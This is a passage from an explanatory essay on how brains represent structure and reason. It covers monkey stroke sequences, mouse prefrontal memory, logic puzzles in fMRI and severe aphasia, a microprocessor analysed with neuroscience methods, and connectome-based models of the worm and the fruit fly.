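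This is better evidence of structure than the recurring strokes were, and it weakens the reviewer's objection, because a monkey that chose each stroke afresh would have less need to keep track of its place in a rule. In an abstract for a talk at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, Tian compares the strokes in the ventral premotor cortex to words and the rules in the pre-supplementary motor area to syntax. But the rule is much simpler than the syntax of a human language, since counting through one shape and then the next requires no recursion. Nobody has yet shown how the brain combines the signal for a role in one region with the signal for a stroke in the other, which is the binding problem again.

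Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *A neural circuit algorithm for action grammar*, trained an artificial neural network on a shorter, two-shape version of the rule. The network had no built-in symbols or counters. Before it started a sequence such as three circles and two lines, its activity moved to a state that encoded the two numbers along perpendicular directions. As the network produced the circles, its activity advanced along a path specific to circles, then crossed to the path for lines while preserving the second number. The network could also produce sequences longer than any it had trained on by starting further along the same two directions.

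The network supports both sides of the old dispute. It learned the rule from examples, as connectionists said a network could, and what it learned amounts to a procedure with separate, reusable parts, as Fodor said thinking requires. Liu and colleagues predict that recordings from monkeys will show each feature of the network's activity, but these predictions are still untested.

Forecasters can no longer use this kind of drawing as a test of machine performance. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published a program that learned new handwritten characters from single examples by building them out of strokes, and Tian's task is partly modeled on that work. The monkey recordings add evidence about one step of the method. They suggest that a brain can keep its units, such as strokes, in one place and their order in another, but they don't show how it divides a new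 figure into strokes.

### One memory for sounds and actions

The monkeys reused the same content in different combinations. A brain might also reuse an operation, such as holding something in memory, on different kinds of content. Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) tested this in mice in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*. A mouse heard a high or low tone, waited one second, heard another tone and waited one more second. It then had to lick a spout if the tones matched and hold still if they didn't. During the first wait it had to remember a sound, and during the second wait it had to remember what it was about to do.

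The researchers recorded 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and trained a decoder to identify which tone the mouse had heard, based on their activity during the first wait. The same decoder could predict from activity during the second wait whether the mouse was going to lick. The prefrontal cortex therefore used a common subspace for both memories. A subspace is a limited set of directions in the space with one axis per neuron. In this case, the direction that separated low from high tones also separated licking from holding still. The more closely the tone and licking directions lined up, the better the mice performed. The effect was weaker in the parietal cortex.

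The first tone did not predict the correct response, because each tone was equally likely to lead to a match. But the mice had begun their training with trials in which the first tone was always low and a second low tone meant they should lick. Osako and colleagues think this may be why "low" lined up with "lick". The early training could also have made the mice inclined to lick when they heard a low tone, in which case both waits involved a memory of something like an action. The researchers ruled out the licking movement itself as the explanation, but an inclination to lick is harder to rule out.

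Osako and colleagues also found four groups of prefrontal neurons with different response patterns. One group mainly distinguished the tones while they were playing, and another, the memory group, carried information during both waits. This contrasts with the brain-wide analysis by Posani and colleagues, which found few distinct types of neuron. Osako and colleagues suggest that groups may form when a task requires different responses to the same sound. To test what the groups do, they silenced each one in an artificial network trained to reproduce the recordings. Silencing the memory group impaired performance during the waits but not during the tones. In the mice, they switched off whole regions, which worsened performance at almost every stage, so this could not show what each group does.

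The work appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in August 2026. According to MIT, Buschman says the result means the brain doesn't have to build a new circuit for holding information every time it learns a task. *Compositional architecture* provides some support from monkeys, which had to remember a location and then either look towards it or avoid it. A common subspace held the location in both tasks, and a separate one indicated the task. However, in *Recycling of prefrontal subspaces dynamically multiplexes information*, Wentz, Brincat and colleagues dispute the usual assumption that a subspace carries one kind of information at a time. If they are right, a shared subspace may be less like a dedicated memory module than it appears.

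### Brain waves as stencils

Spatial computing is a theory of how the brain controls what it holds in mind. *Working memory control dynamics follow principles of spatial computing* (Lundqvist, Brincat and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an item's role depends on where in the prefrontal cortex its neurons are active. Suppose a monkey has to remember pictures of an apple and then a boat. Neurons that respond to each object are scattered throughout the region. When the apple appears, slow beta waves suppress most of the cortex but spare certain patches, so only the apple neurons in those patches become strongly active. When the boat appears, the waves spare different patches, and the boat neurons there respond. To recall the first item, the brain only needs to excite the first set of patches again.

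This is another way of solving the binding problem. In the arithmetic example, a role was a pattern that multiplied the word, and here it is a pattern of excitation that determines which of the word's neurons take part. The brain could use this method on an object new to the task without rewiring, because the patches don't depend on the object. The drawback is redundancy, since every patch must contain neurons for every object.

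Lundqvist and colleagues tested the theory on recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. Faster gamma waves, which rise where beta waves fall, carried information about which item the monkey needed next but little about what the item was. The spikes of individual neurons carried both. In one monkey, the patches involved in storing and retrieving items stayed the same from session to session, although the objects changed. In another task, 69 of 480 neurons responded selectively to an object when the monkey first saw it, compared with 154 during the test, even when the test object was the same. The theory predicts this change, because a test object has a different role from an object to be remembered.

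*To flexibly organize thought, the brain makes use of space* (Orenstein, 2026) describes a newer study by Zhen Chen, Earl Miller and others. Alpha and beta waves, at about 10 to 30 cycles a second, carried information about the rules of a task, and spikes carried less information about the stimuli wherever these waves were strong. When the animals made mistakes, the waves were unusual mainly if the mistake concerned a rule, such as the order of the shapes, rather than which shapes they were. Miller, who helped propose the theory, accepts that it needs more evidence and says it should account for the fact that brain waves usually travel.

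All of this evidence is also correlational. The silencing experiment by Hou and colleagues showed that waves at a site can carry information about a decision without the local neurons contributing to it. Beta waves might direct the neurons, or they might be a by-product of whatever does.

### How to tell the accounts apart

Each of the three accounts could be true of a different area, but they make conflicting predictions about what happens to an item's neurons when the item's role changes. If the ventral premotor cortex holds symbols, the pattern for a circle should be the same whether it comes first or second, and another region should keep track of the order. Spatial computing predicts that the circle would activate different patches in the two positions. The memory module in mice should use the same neurons for any content, wherever those neurons are in the prefrontal cortex.

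One could test the first two predictions by showing a monkey a figure, hiding it, and making the monkey wait before drawing it from memory, so that it has to keep several strokes in mind at once. The existing recordings can't settle whether the predictions hold, because the figure stayed on the screen while the monkey drew and the main comparison used only the first stroke of each drawing. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* provides some evidence from a related task, in which monkeys saw a series of targets and had to reproduce it forwards or backwards. The first, second and third actions occupied separate subspaces, so the same target produced different activity depending on its position in the plan. This fits a code that combines items with roles, but it doesn't establish spatial computing, which also requires neurons with the same role to be near each other.

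Spatial computing conflicts most directly with the mouse study on that requirement. The theory needs patches a few hundred micrometres across, but Osako and colleagues found that a neuron's location did not indicate which group it belonged to. The species and tasks differ, so the clearest comparison would come from recording both spikes and waves across a wide area in the same animals.

Interventions could test both accounts further. Osako and colleagues point to methods that use patterned light to control chosen individual neurons. If their account is right, silencing only the memory neurons should make a mouse forget the tone in the first wait and the plan in the second, while silencing an equal number of neighbouring neurons should have much less effect. If spatial computing is right, strengthening the beta waves in one set of patches should make an animal confuse the order of two objects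 but still recognise both. The mouse researchers plan to inhibit their groups of neurons at different stages of the task, so part of this test may come soon.

Even a clear winner would not show how the brain represents a sentence. A stroke or a tone can take a position in a sequence, but none of the animals had to represent one thing acting on another, as in "dog bites man". *Reasoning with programs in replay* proposes that the brain binds things to such arbitrary roles through replay. If so, the order in which the cells fire would bind things to roles, as multiplication does in the four-neuron example, and a recording averaged over time would not show that order.

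## Logic puzzles in the scanner and after the loss of language

English sentences show who did what to whom, so people could reason by putting sentences together in their heads. Many philosophers and linguists have argued that people do reason this way, although Fodor's language of thought hypothesis does not require it.

Thoughts and sentences both seem to consist of small parts nested inside larger ones. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* that computer programs and melodies do too, so the resemblance is little evidence that reasoning depends on language. To test whether it does, they scanned healthy people to see whether the brain's language areas work harder when a puzzle demands more logic, and they gave puzzles to two people who had lost most of their language.

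### Mapping one brain at a time

The language network consists of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, that become active when a person understands or produces language. The multiple demand network lies in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides and becomes more active during many kinds of difficult tasks, such as arithmetic. People with damage to it tend to do worse on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

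The exact position of these areas varies from person to person. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* reports that in individual brains, language areas in the side of the prefrontal cortex lie next to areas for cognitive control without overlapping them, but averaging many brains hides the borders. If one spot belongs to the language network in half the volunteers and to the multiple demand network in the other half, the average scan will show a spot that responds to both sentences and puzzles, although no volunteer has one. For abstract reasoning, too, the pattern of connections in a person's own brain predicts where a task will activate the prefrontal cortex better than the group average does, according to *Connectome fingerprinting predicts prefrontal cortical activation during abstract reasoning*.

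Kean and colleagues therefore mapped both networks separately in each volunteer. To find the language network, they had people read sentences and lists of made-up words, and looked for areas that responded more to the sentences. To find the multiple demand network, they had people remember the positions of either four or eight squares on a small grid, and looked for areas that responded more to eight. They then examined how those areas responded during the logic puzzles.

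### Why earlier scans disagreed

Earlier scanning studies had supported both sides. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks*, combined results from 38 articles and found that deduction activated several areas on the left, including the inferior frontal gyrus. This strip of cortex contains Broca's area, which neuroscientists have long associated with grammar. Monti, Osherson and colleagues, however, in *Functional neuroanatomy of deductive inference*, compared hard arguments with easy ones that were just as complex linguistically, so any extra activity should have come from the logic. They concluded that this activity came from a network independent of language.

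Part of the conflict arises because people have to read an argument before they can reason about it. If researchers compare reasoning with a simple baseline task, they also measure brain activity from reading. Monti and Osherson argue in *Logic, language and the brain* that language matters only at this early stage, when people turn the words into a nonverbal form. *Seeing inferences* reviews evidence that fits this account. Activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus predicts whether people have grasped the logical structure of the premises, even when they then draw the wrong conclusion.

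Scans that compared deduction with induction also gave inconsistent results. *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* describes early work that linked deduction to the right hemisphere and induction to the left, and a later study that found some areas of the left frontal lobe more active during deduction and others more active during induction.

### Three puzzles in the scanner

Kean and colleagues scanned 29 adults, of whom 17 did an induction task, 23 did a deduction task and 17 did a task with pictures.

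In the induction task, volunteers had to discover the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as [5 7] into [7 5 7]. The rule here might be to copy the last number to the front, or to copy the second number to the front. A longer list can distinguish the two, since [8 6 3] becomes [3 8 6 3] under the first rule and [6 8 6 3] under the second. After eight lists, the researchers revealed the rule and asked the volunteers to apply it to two more. They compared brain activity while the volunteers looked for the rule with activity while they applied it.

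The deduction task used arguments about blocks. For example, one premise might be that if a block is large, it isn't yellow. In an easy problem, participants are also told that the block is large, and they judge whether it follows that the block isn't yellow. In a hard problem, they are told that the block *is* yellow, and they judge whether it follows that the block isn't large. Both conclusions are valid and the sentences are about equally complex, but people find it harder to reason backwards from the colour. In half the problems, made-up words such as "tep" replaced words such as "block".

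In the picture task, volunteers looked for the odd one out among four geometric images. An easy set might contain three identical simple shapes and one different one. In a hard set, volunteers had to work out a rule that three of the images followed. In an invented example, three shapes have as many dots as sides, and the fourth has one dot too many. This takes induction to guess the rule and deduction to eliminate images that break it.

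The language network responded strongly to sentences but hardly at all to the extra demands of logic:

| Comparison | Difference in the language network's response (% signal change) |
|---|---|
| Sentences versus made-up words | 1.55 |
| Finding a rule versus applying it | 0.26 |
| Hard versus easy arguments | −0.04 |
| Hard versus easy pictures | 0.15 |

Of the three logic comparisons, only the one for rules showed a statistically reliable difference, about a sixth as large as the one for sentences. The arguments about blocks activated the language network about as much as ordinary sentences did, as expected, since people had to read them. But hard arguments activated it no more than easy ones, although people were slower and less accurate on the hard ones. Unusually, real words also activated it no more than made-up words. Kean and colleagues suspect that people treated "block" and "tep"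 alike, as variables whose meaning didn't matter.

However, subtracting the brain activity for easy arguments from that for hard ones removes whatever the two have in common. If the language network carried out a step that every deduction needs, this comparison would miss it. Kean and colleagues also accept that the language network might take part too briefly for fMRI to detect.

### Two people with severe aphasia

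Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage. S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, both had extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal lobes and scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They had great difficulty working out who did what to whom in sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin".

The researchers gave them the number puzzles on paper. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither score differed reliably from those of 40 healthy people of similar age, who each tried ten rules. Comparing one person with a group can miss a mild impairment, but the patients' scores on the picture puzzles make one less likely. Each puzzle asked them to choose the missing piece of a pattern. S.A. got 25 out of 30 and G.S. got 26, which put them 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages, or roughly in the top 1% and top 4%.

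The patients could also communicate some of the rules with gestures or sketches, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. G.S. drew a rule that inserted each number's position in the list after the number. Using that rule required him to link each number to its position, a simple binding problem that he could still solve with numbers but no longer reliably with the nouns in a sentence.

Kean and colleagues studied only two patients because very severe aphasia is rare. People with milder aphasia might reason with whatever remains of their language network, so only very severe cases are informative. Even one clear case of preserved reasoning is enough to refute the claim that everyone needs an intact language network to reason.

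A better objection is that the patients' brains may have reorganised. S.A. had taken part in research for more than three decades, so other areas had plenty of time to take over from the damaged ones, much as they seemed to in the monkeys whose parietal cortex Jeurissen and colleagues silenced. The scans help answer this objection because the healthy volunteers had no damage to adapt to, and their language networks still did not respond much to the logic puzzles. Kean told Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*, that either method alone leaves room for other explanations.

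Other researchers have found that people with more severe aphasia also tend to reason worse. Kean and colleagues reply that strokes often damage neighbouring areas as well, so a patient can lose two abilities that do not depend on each other.

The patients provide little evidence about deduction, because S.A. and G.S. could not read well enough to attempt the arguments about blocks, and the picture puzzles mix deduction with induction. Coetzee, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning*, partly fill this gap. They used magnetic pulses to temporarily reduce activity in part of Broca's area in 15 healthy volunteers, who then judged whether pairs of statements meant the same thing. Some pairs tested logic. In one, the first statement ruled out Z whenever X or Y was true, and the second ruled out both X and Y whenever Z was true. Other pairs tested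 grammar, with differently worded statements about who gave what to whom. The pulses made people worse at the grammar problems but did not reliably affect the logic problems. Pulses to a frontal area associated with deduction appeared to impair logic instead, but the drop in scores was too small to be statistically reliable. This was a small experiment on one part of the language network, so the case that language is unnecessary remains stronger for induction than for deduction.

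### One reasoning system or several

In the scans, hard arguments activated the multiple demand network no more than easy ones did, although many scientists had expected the network to be important for logic in general. Finding rules and solving the hard picture puzzles both activated it strongly. A search of the whole brain found a different set of frontal and parietal areas that responded more to the hard arguments than to the easy ones.

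This result also casts some doubt on a possibility that *Naturalistic spatial education engages distinct neural processes* raises, that the multiple demand network simply tracks effort. People's speed and mistakes suggest that the hard arguments took more effort, so the network should have responded to them if it tracked effort.

Some theories hold that a single mechanism carries out both induction and deduction, by generating hypotheses and eliminating those that conflict with the evidence. If so, one might expect both to activate the same areas. But in the study by Kean and colleagues, the induction task used numbers, feedback and repeated guesses, while the deduction task used sentences and a single judgement. The researchers acknowledge that the contents of the problems might explain some of the difference in activation.

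The group's other studies make the distinction less clear-cut. In *Deductive and Inductive Processing Dissociate in the Human Brain* (Kean, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2024), 16 volunteers did similar tasks, and two left frontal areas that responded to deduction responded only weakly to induction. But *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, a 2025 preprint led by Kean, describes a network of frontal areas, separate from the multiple demand network, that responds strongly to both kinds of reasoning, and to picture puzzles, multiplication and division. Perhaps deduction and induction share this network, and induction also needs the multiple demand network to keep track of several guesses while checking them.

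Brain damage gives more direct evidence of what people need for reasoning, and this evidence favours a shared system. For *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) recruited 247 patients with damage on one side of the brain. In the analogy test, patients had to pick which of two sets of numbers followed the same rule as a third. The deduction test used comparisons like the one between Ann and Cat, including some that couldn't be answered, such as when we know only that both are taller than Bea.

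On the analogy test, patients with right frontal damage scored 63%, compared with 73% for patients with left frontal damage and 79% for healthy people. On the comparisons without an answer, the right frontal group scored 48%, about what they would get by guessing, while the left frontal group scored 66% and healthy people 76%. On comparisons with an answer, the two frontal groups did not differ reliably. Mole and colleagues mapped the patients' damage and found that low scores on both tests, and on a standard test of fluid intelligence, went mainly with damage to right frontal areas, though the precise areas differed somewhat between tests.

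These findings do not directly contradict the scans, because comparisons between people may require different operations from "if–then" arguments. Damage to one frontal lobe can also affect several neighbouring networks, the same problem Kean and colleagues raise about aphasia. Mole and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effects of damage to places that tend to be damaged together, but this is hard to do for networks that lie side by side. The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that one system handles every kind of reasoning equally, but it does not establish where the divisions are.

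### Learning to reason and talking to oneself

S.A. and G.S. had used language for decades before they lost it. They may have needed it as children to learn to reason, even if they no longer needed it as adults. Kean and colleagues leave this question open, and research on children hasn't settled it. Some experiments suggest that infants who can't yet talk can rule out one of two possibilities and infer the other. In other experiments, children as old as two and a half failed at simple inferences of this kind. Those children may have lacked the necessary language or been unable to keep track of the task.

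Many people also feel that they reason by talking to themselves. In some experiments, people do worse on nonverbal problems while repeating words or syllables, which suggests that inner speech helps. But repeating syllables mainly occupies areas for producing and hearing speech, which are separate from the language network. It can also be distracting in itself, so researchers need to compare it with an equally difficult nonverbal distraction, but many have not done so.

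Inner speech could still be useful without being the medium of reasoning. Kean and colleagues compare words to written digits and diagrams, which let people set aside an intermediate result and come back to it. For example, someone multiplying 719 by 41 can keep the partial products on paper while still doing the multiplication mentally.

### Where the brain reasons and how

Kean and colleagues located brain areas that are active during reasoning, and gave good evidence that those areas do not work with English sentences. They did not find out what the areas work with instead, or what steps the areas carry out when, for example, someone is told that large blocks are never yellow and works out that a yellow block isn't large.

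According to the theory of mental logic, the brain applies rules to abstract symbols. It might suppose that the block is large, derive that the block isn't yellow, notice the contradiction, and reject the supposition. Kean and colleagues think the most promising theory of this type is the probabilistic language of thought, which treats thoughts as something like short computer programs that can also represent uncertainty.

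According to the theory of mental models, the person instead imagines the possibilities. The rule allows small yellow blocks, small blocks of other colours, and large blocks of other colours. Once she learns that the block is yellow, the only possibility left is that it is small. Or she might use a template from familiar situations, such as "If it had rained, the street would be wet, but the street is dry, so it hasn't rained."

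All three methods give the same answer without needing sentences, but they make different predictions about the brain. If people reason by imagining spatial arrangements, hard arguments should activate areas for spatial imagery and working memory. The multiple demand network, which the researchers had located with a spatial memory task, did not respond more to hard arguments, which is weak evidence against this version of mental models. The results from Mole and colleagues also weigh against it. If spatial imagery in the right hemisphere were essential, right frontal damage should have been especially harmful for comparisons that people can arrange along a line, but it was not.

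More scans of this kind could narrow down the possible methods but are unlikely to reveal which one the brain uses. Each voxel combines the activity of an enormous number of neurons, and blood flow takes seconds to change, about as long as someone may take to solve one of these problems. The scans therefore can't show which cells stand for "large" and "yellow", how the brain links them to the block, or the order of the steps that lead to the conclusion.

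An engineer who wanted to use the brain's method could learn from this work to separate reasoning from language, but would not learn how to build the part that reasons. Kean told Dolan that this separation may not be the only design that works, and that artificial systems may achieve similar abilities with very different representations. A machine that reasons entirely in text could therefore match people on all of these puzzles, and its scores would not help a forecaster predict when a machine will use the brain's method.

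## A microprocessor, a worm and a fly whose wiring is known

Scanners blur neurons together and electrodes miss most of them, so complete data might reveal how a brain reasons. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this idea on a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They studied it with neuroscientists' methods and checked whether the results explained how it works.

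### Neuroscience on a chip

The chip has 3,510 transistors, which are electronic switches. The Visual6502 team removed the casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced every connection. Neuroscientists make a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections, in much the same way. A simulation built from the chip's map can run old video games and shows the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three kinds of behaviour. The simulation was too slow for them to play the games, so they studied the chip as each game started up.

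A good explanation of the chip would describe how it repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. Circuits called adders do the addition, and each consists of simpler circuits made from a few transistors.

Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game when removed. Even these transistors aren't specialised for a game, because each belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that any program might use. Someone who found that an animal needed certain cells for only one behaviour might mistakenly conclude that those cells were specialised for it.

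Jonas and Kording then counted each switch from off to on as a spike. A few transistors spiked at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the pixel most recently displayed. Neurons that behaved this way would easily be mistaken for brightness detectors, but none of the five transistors given as examples had a direct role in setting the brightness. Their activity was probably related to brightness because both changed between stages of the game.

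A model that assumed the transistors work independently failed badly at predicting how large groups of them would behave, even though most pairs were only weakly correlated. Recordings from brains show the same combination, and researchers often treat it as a clue to how neurons interact. The chip's transistors interact in a very simple way, but the correlations did not reveal it.

Other methods found patterns that were real but not very informative. Averaging the activity over parts of the chip, as a local field potential does for brain tissue, revealed rhythms that differed from place to place but were by-products of the computation. When Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors in six signals, some closely followed the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both matter to how the chip works, but knowing only that they were present would not have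 been enough to work out the cycle of instructions.

A brain is very unlike a chip, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge, so methods that fail on the chip might still work on a brain. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors, and work in parallel on a much larger scale. Brains also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. But Jonas and Kording argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It does the same thing every time, and experimenters can measure or remove any part of it. Brains also share some of the features that made the chip results misleading, such as rhythms and parts that contribute to many behaviours.

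The reply is persuasive about the methods as Jonas and Kording used them, but they did not design tasks to isolate one operation. Their chip was starting a video game, which uses much of the chip at once. They accept that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single piece of arithmetic. Good brain experiments try to isolate operations in a similar way. Tian and colleagues, for example, moved a shape around the screen to separate a monkey's choice of stroke from the shape's location. The chip study is therefore weak evidence against carefully designed experiments, but it gives good reason to doubt that a large enough recording would be sufficient to explain how a system works.

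The chip also shows that copying a system doesn't require understanding what it is doing. The map was enough for a faithful simulation because engineers know exactly how a transistor's output depends on its input. Neuroscientists don't know how the output of most neurons depends on their input, even in a tiny worm.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. The usual form, a hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how John White and colleagues spent 15 years mapping them, tracing neurons through printed electron microscope images with coloured pens. The map they published in 1986 contained about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let electrical current pass directly between cells. It was a composite of five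 animals, including a larva and a male. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms and found that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

No computer model yet reproduces the worm's full behaviour. A real worm searches for food, sleeps, and learns to avoid chemicals it associates with harm. OpenWorm, a community project begun in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel from the neurons to the body and not back. BAAIWorm, from 2024, includes this feedback and moves in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical, but it contains only 136 neurons. Its builders adjusted the synapses until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms, and they could check their models of single neurons against electrical recordings from only five cells.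 *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a later model that focuses on a core set of neurons controlling forward and backward crawling.

A full model needs more than the wiring diagram, which omits much of what determines how signals spread. The diagram shows that one neuron connects to another, but often not whether the connection excites or inhibits the second neuron, or how strongly. The worm neuron AFD, for instance, has the chemical machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY but excites it, because AFD also releases neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that carry signals. Neuropeptides can drift through the surrounding fluid to cells with no synapse from the sender, a route that a map of synapses can't show. The map also doesn't show how each cell responds to its input. Many of the worm's neurons vary their voltage gradually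 instead of firing spikes, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few.

### Measuring how signals spread

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) measured how much difference these omissions make. The researchers engineered worms whose neurons could be switched on with light and glowed when active. They activated one neuron every 30 seconds and filmed how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, directly or through neurons in between.

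Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other than neurons linked only through intermediate cells. But in a large share of the directly connected pairs, activating the first neuron had no detectable effect on the second.

To compare the anatomy with the measurements fairly, Randi and colleagues had to consider every route a signal could take. They simulated the whole network, using strengths from the connectome and signs (excitatory or inhibitory) estimated from which genes each neuron uses. They scored the predictions with *R*², which one can write as

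*R*² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from always guessing the average),

with the errors added up over all pairs. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than guessing the average response every time. The simulation scored below 0. Pairs that it expected to respond strongly did tend to respond more than the others, but as a prediction of how much each neuron would respond, it was worse than the average.

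Wrong guesses about strength and sign explained only part of the failure. When a computer chose the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections, the agreement improved but was still poor. Randi and colleagues then tested mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides and some other signalling chemicals in the normal way. The anatomy predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better, because these chemicals can carry signals between neurons that are not directly connected. In normal worms, for example, the neuron RID activated three types of neuron to which it has no direct connection. These responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only through chemicals released outside synapses, some of them within a second.

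The engineered worms were sluggish, and the researchers held them still, so signals may spread differently in a healthy worm that is free to move. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing and about how neurons respond, which may explain some of its errors. But the measurements alone show that many connected neurons did not affect each other. When the researchers recorded spontaneous activity in other worms, a model based on the atlas was better than the wiring at predicting which neurons would be active together.

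Someone with only a preserved worm and a perfect map of its synapses would therefore lack information needed to copy the worm. The problem may be less severe in larger brains, because chemicals take longer to drift across them. But the mammalian cortex also uses neuropeptides, and nobody has made a comparable atlas of a mammal's brain.

### A fly's brain with one adjustable number

The adult fruit fly is a much bigger test. Its central brain connectome, from the FlyWire project, contains more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes an extremely simple simulation based on this map. It worked well for some circuits, which was surprising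 given the experience with the worm.

They used the same equations for every neuron. Let *v* be a neuron's voltage above its resting level, and let *g* be the input it has recently received. Between spikes,

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − *v*) / *T* and d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*,

where *T* is 20 milliseconds and *τ* is 5. The input fades quickly, and the voltage follows it more slowly and leaks away. When *v* reaches 7 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to the resting level. The spike changes *g* in each receiving neuron by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two, upwards if the sender is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. With these values, a single spike has to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. A spike that arrives through fewer needs help from others at around the same time.

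The number of synapses came from the connectome, and other software predicted from the images which chemical each neuron releases. The researchers adjusted only the 0.275 and took the remaining values from earlier work.

They tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model made MN9 fire every time. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

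For a broader test, they took 106 types of neuron from the fly's main feeding area and predicted which ones would activate MN9. They then switched on each type in living flies with light and watched the proboscis:

| Model's prediction | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Would activate MN9 | 10 | 1 |
| Would not activate MN9 | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types moved the proboscis, so predicting no movement for every type would have been right about 92. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, since 10 of the 11 were correct. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with the experiments, or 84% without this set of 106.

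Some of the predictions were new. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food, but in the model these neurons inhibited MN9. When Shiu and colleagues activated them in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar water but not to strong sugar water, as the model had predicted.

The model also identified the main neurons in a separate circuit that makes flies groom their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to one cell in this circuit, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings confirmed it. A prediction based only on the synapse counts would probably have been wrong. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that suppress the cell, but nobody has yet tested this explanation in a fly.

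The model's failures can be traced to its simplifications. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so switching on an inhibitory neuron alone has no effect. In a real fly, one inhibitory neuron can silence another and so release a third. This difference may be why the model wrongly predicted that a neuron called Phantom would not move the proboscis. The model also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. It does not include gap junctions or the effects of hunger. Shiu and colleagues do not trust its exact firing rates.

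The model's synapses also never change, so it cannot learn. A real male fly remembers being rejected by a female and courts less afterward. The model covers the path of a signal from the sense organs to a movement, but not the storage and later use of knowledge.

### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, the company where Shiu now works, released a video of a simulated fly walking, grooming and drinking. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calling it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". The company had combined Shiu's 2024 model with NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body developed by researchers in Lausanne. Futurism also reports that the brain model predicts motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure matches the score on the 106 types of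 neuron, which came from testing whether a real fly's proboscis moved and doesn't measure how well a virtual fly behaves.

The new part was the link between brain and body, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted at the time that Eon had not released it. The most detailed description is in a Spanish blog post, Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026). According to the post, the program turns events such as contact with food into input for the matching sensory neurons, and updates the loop every 15 milliseconds. A few neurons then control the body. Two types set the direction, another sets the forward speed, and MN9 extends the proboscis.

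If that is right, the brain model controls when the fly turns or speeds up, but the connectome does not explain how the fly coordinates its six legs to take a step. It could hardly do so, because the FlyWire map lacks the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The engineers also had to choose how each output neuron would affect the body. These choices draw on real experiments, but they make it harder to tell how much of the behaviour comes from the wiring.

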